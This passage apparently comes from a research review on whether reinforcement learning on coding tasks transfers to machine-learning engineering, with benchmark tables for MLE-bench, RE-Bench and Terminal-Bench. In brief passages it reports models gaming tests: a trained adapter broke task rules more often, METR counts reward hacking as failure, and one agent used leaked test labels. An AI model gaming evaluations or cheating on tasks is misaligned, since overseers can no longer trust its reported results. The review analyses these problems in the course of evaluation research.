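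That leaves four ML tasks that the model could have solved. The trained model's other four successes might include all of these or none. If the starting model's one success was an ML task, the ML score could have fallen. The rise from one success to five is therefore compatible with almost any amount of transfer to ML engineering.

Terminal-Bench 3 also includes machine learning as one of seven subject areas. The trained model passed 8 of the 66 tasks that counted, compared with 1 of 74 for the starting model. The paper doesn't break these results down by subject either.

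Some indirect evidence suggests that the new habits would help. Desai and colleagues had a language model classify 526 failures by leading agents on ten of the SWE-Marathon tasks, including three ML tasks. It found some weakness in how the agent checked its own work in 524 of them. Better checking might have prevented many of these failures, but a label that applies to nearly all of them is little help in identifying which ones.

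### A repeat with another model

Two of the same researchers, Mehta and Chen (2026), soon ran a larger set of tests on a different model, from NVIDIA, in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*. They trained five separate adapters, each on one kind of task. They trained the coding adapter only on software tasks, with a pass/fail reward. They ran most tests several times per task and measured the starting model themselves in every comparison.

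The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| | Kimi K2.7 Code | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Partial credit | Pass/fail |
| SWE-Bench Pro (version 2 for Nemotron) | +4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| DeepSWE | +12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | +4.7 (−0.7 to 9.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a harness used in training | Not tested | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
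| Terminal-Bench 2.1, in an unfamiliar harness | +14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
| SWE-bench Verified (the human-checked subset) | Not tested | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |

The second study confirms that coding RL can improve a strong model on coding tasks outside the training set, and shows that it can work without partial credit. The two studies' models and tasks differ too much to say which reward works better.

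On the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, Nemotron gained 6.3 points in a harness it had trained in and 1.6 points in an unfamiliar one. The difference could still be due to chance, but it casts some doubt on Kimi's 14.6-point gain in the same unfamiliar harness, where the starting score came from another organization's runs.

Other systems have had the same trouble. *Orchard* (2026) tested two models trained for software repair, with scores of 64.0% and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, in unfamiliar harnesses. Their scores fell, in some cases because the models could no longer produce correctly formatted commands. *Orchard* presents a competing model, so it has a reason to stress this weakness, but a coding model might also fail an MLE-bench contest because it can't operate the harness, even if it could solve the problem.

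The gain from training also depended on reasoning effort. On software tasks held out from training, Nemotron gained 8.6 points at the medium effort used in training, but only 2.4 at full effort. Going from medium to full effort raised the starting model's score from 31.1% to 35.4% and lowered the trained model's from 39.7% to 37.8%. The starting model may be able to get part of the gain from training by thinking for longer.

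Mehta and Chen tested the coding adapter only on coding. The adapter trained on questions about PDF documents raised the pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of office work done through software tools, by 8.0 points, although its training had included no such tools. It also raised the share of tasks in which the model broke the rules from 34.7% to 40.0%. An ML benchmark would need to measure rule-breaking as well as performance, because a model that trains better predictors but more often tunes them on the test data is not a better research engineer.

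### Does coding practice help outside code?

Earlier experiments measured the effects of coding RL on a wider range of subjects, mostly with smaller models and questions with a single answer. Some found broad benefits. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues rewarded a model for writing software fixes similar to developers' fixes, without running any code. The model also improved on five kinds of test outside its training: writing short functions, using code libraries, predicting what code does, mathematics and general language understanding. A copy trained instead to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) got worse on average.

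*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes RL in about 120,000 coding environments, many of them built from real GitHub issues. It reports improvements in mathematics, general reasoning and other work with tools. *daVinci-Env* (2026) similarly found that training on software repair raised scores in mathematics and, to a smaller extent, science, but barely changed scores on tests of factual recall. This would be expected if the training improves how a model works through a problem but adds few facts, and it suggests that coding practice won't supply missing knowledge about machine learning.

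OpenSWE-32B, a model from *daVinci-Env*, is also one of the two that did badly in unfamiliar harnesses in the *Orchard* tests. So a model can improve at answering questions in many fields and still struggle when the tools change.

Hu and colleagues found much less consistent benefits. Five of the 18 released models they studied were trained with RL on code alone. The table shows the change in each one's accuracy from its starting model, in percentage points.

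| Model | On code | On mathematics and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, 1.5 billion parameters | +4.6 | +4.0 |
| DeepCoder, 14 billion | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 3 billion | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| Absolute Zero Coder, 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

Gains on code poorly predicted what happened outside code for Absolute Zero Coder. The 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions come from the same family and improved by similar amounts on code, but one lost 23 points outside code and the other gained 24. Changes that large may depend more on whether a model still gives its answers in the expected form than on what it knows about law or medicine.

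In the controlled part of the study, the copy trained on code improved at code but got significantly worse on questions that depend on knowledge, such as medical, legal and financial ones. Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two subjects need similar reasoning. Mathematics and code both use exact steps that a program can check, whereas a legal question may require weighing incomplete or conflicting information.

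Research engineering involves both kinds of work. Making a training script run is like other coding, but filling a gap in a paper's description or deciding what a noisy curve means is more like the legal question. By this reasoning, coding RL should help with the first kind and might do nothing for the second. Hu and colleagues didn't test any work that involves running experiments, so this is only an analogy. Their controlled runs also used models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion.

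The starting model may matter as much as the subject. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) applied code-only RL to two versions of a model. The version already trained to follow instructions improved on most tests outside code, while the raw version showed a contrasting pattern. The study also found that training on mathematics often hurt coding, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues saw. Since studies disagree even about mathematics and coding, which are well studied, it would be rash to predict the effect on a third subject that nobody has tested.

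Transfer also depends on how difficult the test is. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on one subject at a time and found that RL on other subjects reliably helped with easier tests, such as writing short functions, but did little or nothing for harder ones, including competition mathematics and recent contest programming. ML engineering tasks are much closer to the hard end. Kimi's gains on Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 are a partial counterexample. Those tasks were almost impossible for the starting model, but they were the same general kind of work as its training.

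Some of the apparent conflict between studies comes from the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics alone. According to Mehta and colleagues, RL carried over to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. This is likely because RL strengthens answers the model already produces, while fine-tuning pushes it towards text from another source and can disturb unrelated skills. Studies of fine-tuned coding models therefore deserve less weight when predicting the effects of RL on code. The result doesn't show that RL on code would help with ML engineering, since both the training subject and the tests were different.

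### From contest problems to software repair

If practice at contest problems didn't even help with repairing software, we would have little reason to expect it to help with research. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is the best-known evidence on whether it helps with software repair, but it shows less about coding RL than it first seems to.

OpenAI compared several models on simulated Codeforces contests and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, had a Codeforces rating of 808. The early reasoning model o1-preview reached 1258, its successor o1 reached 1673, and the later o3 reached 2724. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 points, o1 beat o1-preview by 8.6, and o3 beat o1 by 22.8.

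Contest and repair scores rose together. But these models had RL on a wide range of reasoning problems, and o3 was trained with far more computing power. The tools also changed, because o1-preview hadn't learned to run code or edit files and needed a special harness for the repair tasks. OpenAI reasonably concludes that better reasoning helps with real software work, but the comparison can't separate the effect of contest practice from other factors.

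One model in the paper comes close to isolating the effect of extra coding RL. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI continued o1's RL with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The resulting model, o1-ioi, reached a Codeforces rating of 1807, up from o1's 1673. On the usual reading of such ratings, it would beat o1 about two times in three. Adding a system that generates many solutions and chooses among them raised the rating to 2214. The paper gives no software-repair score for o1-ioi, so it doesn't show whether the extra RL improved software repair, which is the relevant comparison here.

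A second test of practical programming, HackerRank Astra, suggests that the same gain in contest rating doesn't always bring the same gain in practical skill. Its 65 projects involve building features across several files. o1-preview's contest rating was 450 points higher than GPT-4o's, and its Astra score was about 10 points higher. o1 gained another 415 rating points over o1-preview but only 3 points on Astra.

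The most suggestive finding is that, on problems where it was hard to tell whether an answer was right, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. o3 learned to do this through RL, whereas OpenAI had designed a more elaborate checking procedure by hand for o1-ioi. Mehta and colleagues saw the same kind of habit when Kimi wrote a compressor to test its decompressor. Because two quite different training programs led to this habit, it is a good candidate for transfer to research engineering.

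### The missing experiment

The closest published work on ML benchmarks also trains on ML tasks, which the next section covers. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), for example, trains on such tasks and tests on part of MLE-bench. An experiment that trained on code alone would take less time, since it would run the slow ML tasks only in the final test.

An experiment with the controls described earlier would need three copies of one model: one with no further training, one with coding RL that leaves out every task from an ML codebase, and one with the same amount of RL on tasks that use tools but no code, such as answering questions about documents. All three would attempt MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench in a harness that none had trained in. A short test of the harness's basic commands would show whether a copy failed because it lacked ML skill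 or because it didn't know the tools. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results depend on chance.

The test has to be large enough to detect the gain from coding RL. Suppose the untrained copy succeeds on 40% of MLE-bench's 75 contests and coding RL raises this to 50%. With one attempt per contest, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, and the experiment would miss the gain roughly three times in four. With five attempts per contest, or 375 for each copy of the model, the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the chance of detecting the gain rises to about 80%.

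The researcher should also record how often each copy submits something valid and how well its valid submissions score. If coding RL raises only the rate of valid submissions, it is removing programming failures. If it also raises the scores, that would be the first real evidence that practice with code tests improves modeling decisions. A copy that manages to submit on harder contests may lower its own average score, but comparing scores only on contests where both copies submit would fix most of that problem.

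Much of this wouldn't require new training. Mehta and colleagues already have Kimi K2.7 Code before and after coding RL, and Mehta and Chen have the same pair for Nemotron, along with an adapter trained on documents. Both groups could run these models on MLE-bench. Mehta and colleagues could also publish which SWE-Marathon tasks Kimi solved before training and which it solved after, without any new runs.

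## Training directly on machine learning engineering tasks

Several groups have trained models directly on ML engineering tasks. Their experiments show how much a model that can already program gains from this training, though they can't show whether coding skill transfers to ML engineering. If the gain is large, the model hadn't learned everything it needed for these tasks from its earlier coding practice. The experiments also show how far a developer could raise an ML score without coding RL.

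### One model for each contest

Yang and colleagues, whose pizza and tweet contests appeared earlier, trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 12 of MLE-bench's 75 contests. They chose only contests where the model, before training, produced at least one valid submission in 128 tries. They trained a separate copy of the model on each contest until its reward stopped rising, which took one to three days on eight GPUs. In half of the prompts the model had to write a program from scratch, and in the other half it had to improve one of its earlier programs.

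They compared the trained small model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that got no further training. Claude worked on each contest for 24 hours in AIDE, a harness that explores a tree of candidate programs and saves the best one. Over the 12 contests, the small model scored 22% better on average. The table shows six of them. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the first column gives the small model's score in AIDE before training.

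| Contest | Small model before RL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Small model after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Predict which pizza requests succeed | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Rate the similarity of patent phrases | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Diagnose plant diseases from photos | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Identify leaves (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
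| Predict which chatbot answer people prefer (lower is better) | 11.48 | 2.211 | 1.081 |

The 22% is an average of percentage differences, which range from a 72% improvement on leaves to a 35% loss on patents. Some of the wins come more from Claude's failures than from the small model's skill. On one tabular-data contest, Claude averaged 0.645 with a standard error of 0.315. Two runs at about 0.96 and one near zero would give these figures. If so, the small model's 0.951 counts as a 47% win even though it was slightly worse than Claude's working runs.

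The small model also benefited from test scores, which a research engineer shouldn't have. Its training reward was the grader's score on the contest's test data, and the same grader picked the best of its final 128 programs. Claude's harness had to choose a program without seeing test scores. The experiment therefore shows that RL can search hard for a good solution to one known problem, which is different from making a better engineer. Yang and colleagues leave generalization to new tasks for future work. The abstract of a later version includes the qualification that the small model wins "when given enough compute".

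### Why fast programs crowd out better ones

The pizza model that settled on a method taking under a second did so because of how the system collected results. Let π(x) be the chance that the model writes program x, Δt(x) the program's running time and A(x) its advantage. Suppose the machines divide their time between programs according to these chances and start again as soon as a program finishes. In a period T, the number of results from x is then about

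n(x) = π(x) × T / Δt(x)

Each result pushes the model towards x in proportion to A(x), so the total push is

n(x) × A(x) = π(x) × T × A(x) / Δt(x)

(The full update multiplies this by the gradient of log π(x), the change in the model's weights that makes x more likely.) Because the running time is in the denominator, a program that runs ten times faster gets an update ten times as large.

A model might be equally likely to write a simple program that runs for one minute and a better one that runs for ten. If most of its other programs crash, both have positive advantages, say +1 for the fast program and +1.5 for the slow one. With one machine running each program repeatedly, ten minutes produce ten fast results and one slow result. The fast program's advantages add up to 10 × 1 = 10 and the slow one's to 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so training reinforces the worse program almost seven times as strongly.

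Yang and colleagues correct this by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which cancels Δt in the formula. The fast program's total is now 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 and the slow program's is 1 × 10 × 1.5 = 15, so the totals have the same ratio as the advantages. To avoid very large updates, they also divide each running time by the batch average, here 20/11 or about 1.8 minutes. This gives weights of 0.55 and 5.5 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

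The correction is exact only in this simplified case. The actual system starts more programs than it needs and updates the model once enough have finished. A slow program can therefore miss the update, and weighting cannot make up for its missing result. A lucky score from a slow program also counts ten times as much as one from a fast program. On the pizza contest, the correction led the model to try slower methods that scored higher, including one program that ran for 115 seconds. Average running times still tended to fall during training.

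### Credit for a program that nearly works

Yang and colleagues gave programs partial credit for early steps such as loading the data. Before each program ran, an untrained copy of the small model added lines to it that print messages such as "loaded data" and "trained model" after the corresponding steps. A text search then counted the messages in the output to determine how far the program got.

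A complete failure scores −10, and each message adds 0.1. A program that crashes after importing its libraries and loading the data prints two messages and scores −9.8. One that prints all seven messages but saves its predictions in the wrong place scores −9.3. A valid submission gets its contest score, usually between −1 and 1. The differences between failures are much smaller than the gap between a failure and a valid submission, so they matter mainly when nothing works yet. The gap also limits cheating, because a program that printed the messages without doing the work couldn't score more than −9.3.

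Average scores rose faster with these partial rewards. Without them, more training runs failed to produce any valid submission. But the messages show only that a program reached a step. A script that shuffles its training images but not their labels would print all seven messages, and only the final score would reveal the mistake.

### Practice on many contests

To train one model on many contests, a researcher needs them all in the same format. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, packaged more than 200 Kaggle contests this way, with 150 for training and 50 for testing. The model can ask for the task description, check its code, run the code for a score, look up its history or start again. Its reward is

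s = 1 − p/N

where p is its rank on the human leaderboard and N is the number of entries. Coming 200th out of 1,000 earns 0.8. This puts contests with different metrics on one scale. Their main experiments compare eight existing models and don't train any.

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on some ML tasks helps with others. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 recorded runs in which a GPT-4o-mini agent worked on nine tasks, then applied RL on the same tasks. To save time, they started each RL attempt from a saved point partway through a recorded run, and the model took a single step from there. The reward was the resulting improvement in score if the step was a working change to the code, and −1 if the code failed.

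On ten new contests, the trained model improved on the supplied starting program by an average of 15.9%. The average gain grew with the number of tasks used for RL, from almost nothing after fine-tuning alone to about 3% with three tasks, 6% with six and 16% with nine. The training transferred to other ML tasks, but unevenly. Two contests, one on denoising and one on whales, account for almost four-fifths of the average gain, and the gain was less than 2% on six of the ten.

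RL also made one version of the model worse at unfamiliar ML tasks. When Liu and colleagues started with the ordinary instruction-following version, without their own fine-tuning, RL improved performance by 13% on the training tasks but reduced it by 12% on new ones. Since training on some Kaggle contests can make a model worse at others, training on software repair may not help with ML work either.

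In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a much larger improvement. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 134 contests from MLE-Dojo, after removing the 68 that also appear in MLE-bench. They tested it on MLE-bench-Lite, a set of 22 easier contests, with 12 hours for each. The share of contests in which the model would have won a medal rose from 27.3% to 51.5%, or from 6 contests to about 11. GPT-5.2 scored 56.1% on the same test.

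They also trained on single steps, using the model's own work as starting points. The model practices debugging programs that failed and improving programs that worked. The system gives priority to starting points where the last group of attempts had mixed results and room to improve. It scores each starting point by roughly the standard deviation of the rewards times one minus their mean. If half the attempts earn 0.4 and half earn 0.8, the score is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, while a group in which every attempt fails scores zero. Ordinary group-relative training for the same number of steps raised the medal rate only to 34.9%, so the choice of exercises mattered a great deal.

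The starting model could already program, so these gains give some idea of what machine learning engineering requires beyond coding ability. The starting model took 18.5 steps on average to reach its first valid submission, and the trained model took 3.7. More RL on coding tasks might have produced some of that improvement. But 27.3% of the trained model's first valid submissions would have won medals, compared with 10.7% for the starting model, which suggests that it made better modeling decisions as well as crashing less often.

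### Making the experiments cheaper

Training on single steps saves time, but the model never gets a reward for a whole piece of work. Training on complete attempts is much slower, especially if it is on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from attempts by its current version. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, by researchers at Meta AI, describes this as "prohibitively slow" for real contests. The researchers measured an average of 196 seconds per program on 60 contests from MLE-bench. At that rate, if a model makes eight attempts at a contest and runs 20 programs in each, one training step uses 8.7 hours of machine time on that contest.

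The Meta researchers reduced the time by shrinking the datasets. They used language models to generate new contests with a similar structure, because cutting down the real data would have broken the test sets and made the human scores useless for comparison. The new contests have between 50 and 200 examples each, compared with an average of about 4 million in the originals. In one new contest, a program draws pictures of roads, measures how much of each picture consists of edges, adds blur and calculates a damage grade. The model in training is given the pictures and grades and has to find the rule. Programs for the new contests ran for 14 seconds on average, which would cut the 8.7 hours to 38 minutes.

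The reward gives 0.1 for correctly formatted reasoning, 0.3 for a valid submission and up to 0.6 for passing four increasingly difficult score thresholds. After training on 848 invented contests, an 8-billion-parameter model went from three medals to five across the 22 real contests in MLE-bench-Lite. A 14-billion-parameter model went from four to five, and a 30-billion-parameter one from three to six. The paper presents these as gains of 67%, 25% and 101%, but they amount to two, one and three more medals. The largest model's valid submissions also rose from 15 to 22, and it beat the median human entry on eight contests instead of four.

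The gains depended on the harness, as they did for coding models. In AIDE, the largest model won three medals both before and after training, but in another unfamiliar harness its total rose from four to six. On 62 more contests from MLE-Dojo, its average leaderboard score rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 in one harness but only from 26.0 to 28.7 in AIDE. These are useful signs of transfer to unseen ML tasks, but a model can't learn from tiny datasets how to manage a day-long training run or decide whether an expensive experiment is worth doing.

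Predicting results is another way to save time. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, 2026) had a language model predict how each program would score and actually ran only about 10% of the groups of attempts. They report that this made training three to four times faster. Their agents, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, beat open models with 48 and 120 billion on benchmarks outside the training set.

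A predictor that overrates every program equally does no harm, because the group-relative advantage subtracts the mean. But if it overrates complicated programs in particular, the model will learn to write complicated programs, and more training won't fix the problem. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues use the real runs to correct the predicted scores and to check how far off they still are. After a warm-up period, a real result counts twice as much as a predicted one, rising to four times as much if the predictor's squared error then triples.

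Such checks are necessary because predictors are still unreliable. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) found that predicted results identify the better of two programs only about 60% of the time. A faster selector that was right 56% of the time lowered the final scores of all three agents tested with it. *MLE-World* (2026) actually runs a program when the predictor isn't confident, and reports average performance up to 22.1% higher than without predictions. Both papers use predictions to choose between programs during a task, not to train the model that writes the programs.

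### When another model writes the code

One experiment comes close to separating the coding from the rest of research engineering. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that can hand its programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In each of the 242 training tasks, a figure in an ML paper is hidden and Faraday has an hour to reproduce the result. A language model grades the work using a rubric.

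On new papers about AI in other sciences, Faraday scored 8% higher on average than Codex working alone, though both had the same coding agent available. Falck and colleagues say that Faraday was better at implementing the method a paper described and at shrinking an experiment without changing what it tested. Some of the gain may come from learning what the grader scores highly, because the same kind of grader provided the reward in training. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but in cases where the grader had already scored it higher. Even so, the result suggests that a very good coding agent can still improve at deciding what to build.

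### Which training raised the score?

None of the four Kaggle training studies above includes ordinary coding in its main tests, so they do not show whether training on ML tasks also improves software repair. If it does, training a model on ML tasks would raise its scores in both areas, even if coding RL had not improved its ML engineering.

Large companies are interested in training on ML tasks. Meta has worked on it, and most of the researchers behind the prediction method work at Amazon. In *ML-AutoResearch*, a project involving Microsoft Research, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated ML research tasks automatically and fine-tuned models on recorded solutions. They report consistent gains on three ML research benchmarks. This work doesn't prove that the companies trained their released models this way, but it shows that the methods are available.

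*How to game the METR plot*, an online post, claims that OpenAI has been explicit about targeting ML engineering and cybersecurity in its Codex models. This is a secondhand account of the company's aims, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained the models on ML tasks or trained them on code and relied on transfer to improve their ML engineering.

The post is mainly about METR's time horizon. During 2025, the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. According to the post, most tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or ML engineering, and their descriptions were public, so a developer could easily buy or generate similar ones. The post doesn't accuse developers of doing this to raise their horizons, and says they probably have other reasons to train on such tasks. One of the researchers behind the time horizon disagreed with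 parts of the post but agreed that the small number and limited range of tasks were among the main reasons people misinterpreted the horizon. The mix of tasks also makes the horizon a poor measure of coding alone. If ML tasks help determine a model's horizon, the horizon and the model's ML scores will tend to rise together even if coding RL contributes nothing.

In the experiment by Cai, Liu and colleagues, training directly on ML engineering tasks raised the medal rate by 24 percentage points. A released model could therefore improve by that much on MLE-bench without any transfer from coding. But if a new model gets much better at coding and barely improves at ML engineering, transfer was probably weak, because any undisclosed training on ML engineering tasks would normally have raised its score.

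## Coding and machine learning engineering scores of the same models

Developers publish both coding and ML engineering scores for many of their models, so readers can check how often the two rise together. Most of the ML engineering scores come from MLE-bench and RE-Bench. These benchmarks compare models with people in different ways, and a small change in the setup can greatly change either score.

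### Seventy-five old Kaggle contests

To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 finished Kaggle contests. They dropped the ones that Kaggle vets less carefully, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, not counting training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer. The 22 easiest make up MLE-bench-Lite.

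Kaggle often keeps its test data private, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. An agent gets the contest's description and data, one GPU and 24 hours, and submits a file of predictions. It can check that the file has the right format but can't see its score. The predictions must come from a model the agent has built, not from its own knowledge of the answers. A plagiarism detector compares the agent's code with 50 top public solutions.

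The grader then places the submission on the contest's human leaderboard. The top 10% earn at least a bronze medal in contests with 1,000 or more teams, and the top 40% do in contests with fewer than 250. The main score is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal. Only nine people have ever won medals in more than 75 Kaggle contests, so a medal rate of 100% would be very hard to reach. The comparison with people is only approximate, because the test data differ and an agent can use methods invented since the contest.

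In 2024 the best agent was o1-preview in the AIDE harness, with a medal rate of 16.9%. GPT-4o got 8.7% in the same harness. Much of the difference came from producing a usable file at all, since 82.8% of o1-preview's attempts ended in a valid submission and only 54.9% of GPT-4o's did. About 20% of o1-preview's valid submissions won medals, compared with 16% of GPT-4o's. If o1-preview had kept GPT-4o's 16%, its medal rate would have been 13.1%, so roughly half of its lead goes with the extra valid submissions. This is the part of the job that coding practice seems most likely to improve. (The split is rough, because the extra submissions may have come from harder contests.)

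The harness affected medal rates as much as the model did. GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of attempts in one general-purpose harness, 4.4% in another and 8.7% in AIDE, which was built for Kaggle. GPT-4o often stopped early in the general-purpose harnesses, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting it to improve its score until time ran out. Allowing 100 hours instead of 24 raised GPT-4o's medal rate to 11.8%, and allowing o1-preview eight attempts per contest doubled its rate to 34.1%. A second GPU made no clear difference, apparently because GPT-4o never used it.

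The public leaderboard, OpenAI's *MLE-Bench*, shows how far scores have risen since then and how much of the rise came from better harnesses.

| Model | Harness | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 24 | 17.1% |
| o1-preview | R&D-Agent | 24 | 22.4% |
| o3 with GPT-4.1 | R&D-Agent | 24 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5 | R&D-Agent | 12 | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master | 12 | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | InternAgent | 12 | 36.4% |
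| Gemini 3 Pro, with some help from GPT-5 | PiEvolve | 12 | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with some help from GPT-5 | PiEvolve | 24 | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MLEvolve | 12 | 61.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 gained 7 points from a change of harness, about as much as R&D-Agent gained from replacing o1-preview with o3 and GPT-4.1. R&D-Agent's later switch to GPT-5 helped mainly on easy contests, where the medal rate rose from 51.5% to 68.2%. The rate rose from 19.3% to 21.1% on medium contests and fell from 26.7% to 22.2% on hard ones. However, GPT-5 had half as much time.

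The 61.3% is the highest score on the leaderboard without a known leak. An agent that combined several models reached 77.8% in February 2026, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked test labels. OpenAI lists several contests with leaks, including the pizza contest, where a data field reveals which requests succeeded. The small model that Yang and colleagues trained on this contest evidently did not use this field, since its score was far from perfect.

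OpenAI had paused new entries by May 2026, according to warlockee (2026), who submitted an agent that won medals in 20 of the 22 Lite contests. *EurekAgent* (2026), published in June, reports a new agent that won medals in six of seven selected Lite contests, one more than the best earlier agents. Scores are close to the maximum on the Lite set, but not on the hard contests.

High medal rates don't guarantee success at ML engineering in other fields. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia and colleagues (2026) tested AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent on medical imaging challenges, using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human entries, because the agents lacked both medical knowledge and engineering skill. In a conference talk on MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues acknowledged that Kaggle contests come with clean data and a clear metric, whereas real research can also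 require working out what the problem is.

### Seven research engineering tasks

METR built RE-Bench to be closer to the work of an AI researcher. It has only seven tasks, and people and agents attempt them under the same conditions. One task is to restore the performance of a small language model whose word embeddings have been shuffled. METR says a high score requires experimentation, skill at implementation and efficient use of computing power.

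Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's run logs to calculate how often each model reaches METR's pass mark, the average person's result after about eight hours. GPT-4o never passed, and o1-preview passed in 1% of attempts. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 9%, o3 in 19%, GPT-5 in 38% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 62%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed in 97%. Scored this way, RE-Bench can measure almost no further improvement in newer models.

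These pass rates don't reflect progress below the passing threshold, and they come from small samples. A pass rate of 97.4% is consistent with 38 successes in 39 attempts, and with 40 attempts the standard error of a score near 35% is about 7.5 percentage points. All the attempts are at the same seven tasks, so the results are even weaker evidence about research engineering in general.

### Pairs of scores

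Scores for the same model can differ greatly between setups. GPT-5 got 35.1% on MLE-bench in R&D-Agent, but 8% on a 30-contest subset when OpenAI tested it for its system card, the developer's report on a new model's safety tests. The subset may be harder, but the harness probably explains much of the difference. Each row of the table below therefore compares an older and a newer model that took the ML test in the same setup.

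OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* shows its scores only in charts, but an online review, *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, gives the numbers. In OpenAI's ML tests, the model had a GPU and 24 hours, or longer in some experiments. The coding tests are SWE-bench Verified (software repair), SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and Monorepo-Bench (changes to a large internal OpenAI codebase).

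| Older → newer model | Coding | ML engineering | Setup for the ML test | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1-preview | SWE-bench Verified: +8.1 points | MLE-bench: 8.7% → 16.9% | AIDE, 24 hours | Both rise |
| o1-preview → o3 | SWE-bench Verified: +31.4 points | MLE-bench: 22.4% → 30.2% | R&D-Agent, 24 hours; o3 had help from GPT-4.1 | Both rise, coding much more |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | SWE-Lancer: 67% → 80% | MLE-bench, 30 contests: 12% → 17% | OpenAI's, 24 hours | Both rise |
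| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max → GPT-5.2-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 58.1% → 64% | MLE-bench, 30 contests: lower | OpenAI's, 24 hours | ML falls |
| GPT-5.2-Codex → GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0: 64% → 77.3% | OpenAI dropped MLE-bench | None | No comparison |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | SWE-Lancer: higher | RE-Bench: 38% → 35% | METR's; up to 32 million tokens for the newer model | ML stalls |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.3-Codex | Monorepo-Bench: about equal | RE-Bench: 35% → 25% | METR's | Coding stalls, ML falls |

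The coding scores come from less uniform test setups. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview needed a special harness, and OpenAI improved its Codex harness between the last two Codex models.

The two columns move together much less closely than they should if coding skill determined ML engineering skill. The two MLE-bench gains of about 8 points came with repair gains of 8 and 31 points. This may be partly because a developer can train on tasks that closely resemble one benchmark but not the other. METR expects that SWE-bench Verified is quite similar to tasks on which OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a large gain on that benchmark may represent a smaller improvement in general programming ability.

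GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had about twice GPT-5's medal rate on the 30 MLE-bench contests (17% compared with 8%) but did no better than GPT-5 on RE-Bench. An unfamiliar harness is unlikely to explain the RE-Bench result, because the model did worse on METR's tasks when METR ran it in OpenAI's own Codex harness. METR also counts an attempt as a failure if it finds reward hacking, which lowers the scores of models that cheat more often.

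Coding and research engineering scores differ most sharply for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic released on the same day. GPT-5.3-Codex led on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 77.3% to 65.4%, according to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, but Claude Opus 4.6 led on RE-Bench by 97% to 25%. Random variation can't plausibly explain the RE-Bench gap, even with only a few dozen attempts per model. Doing well at command-line work is therefore not enough to do well at research engineering, though it could still be one of several things that help.

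### A general model and its coding sibling

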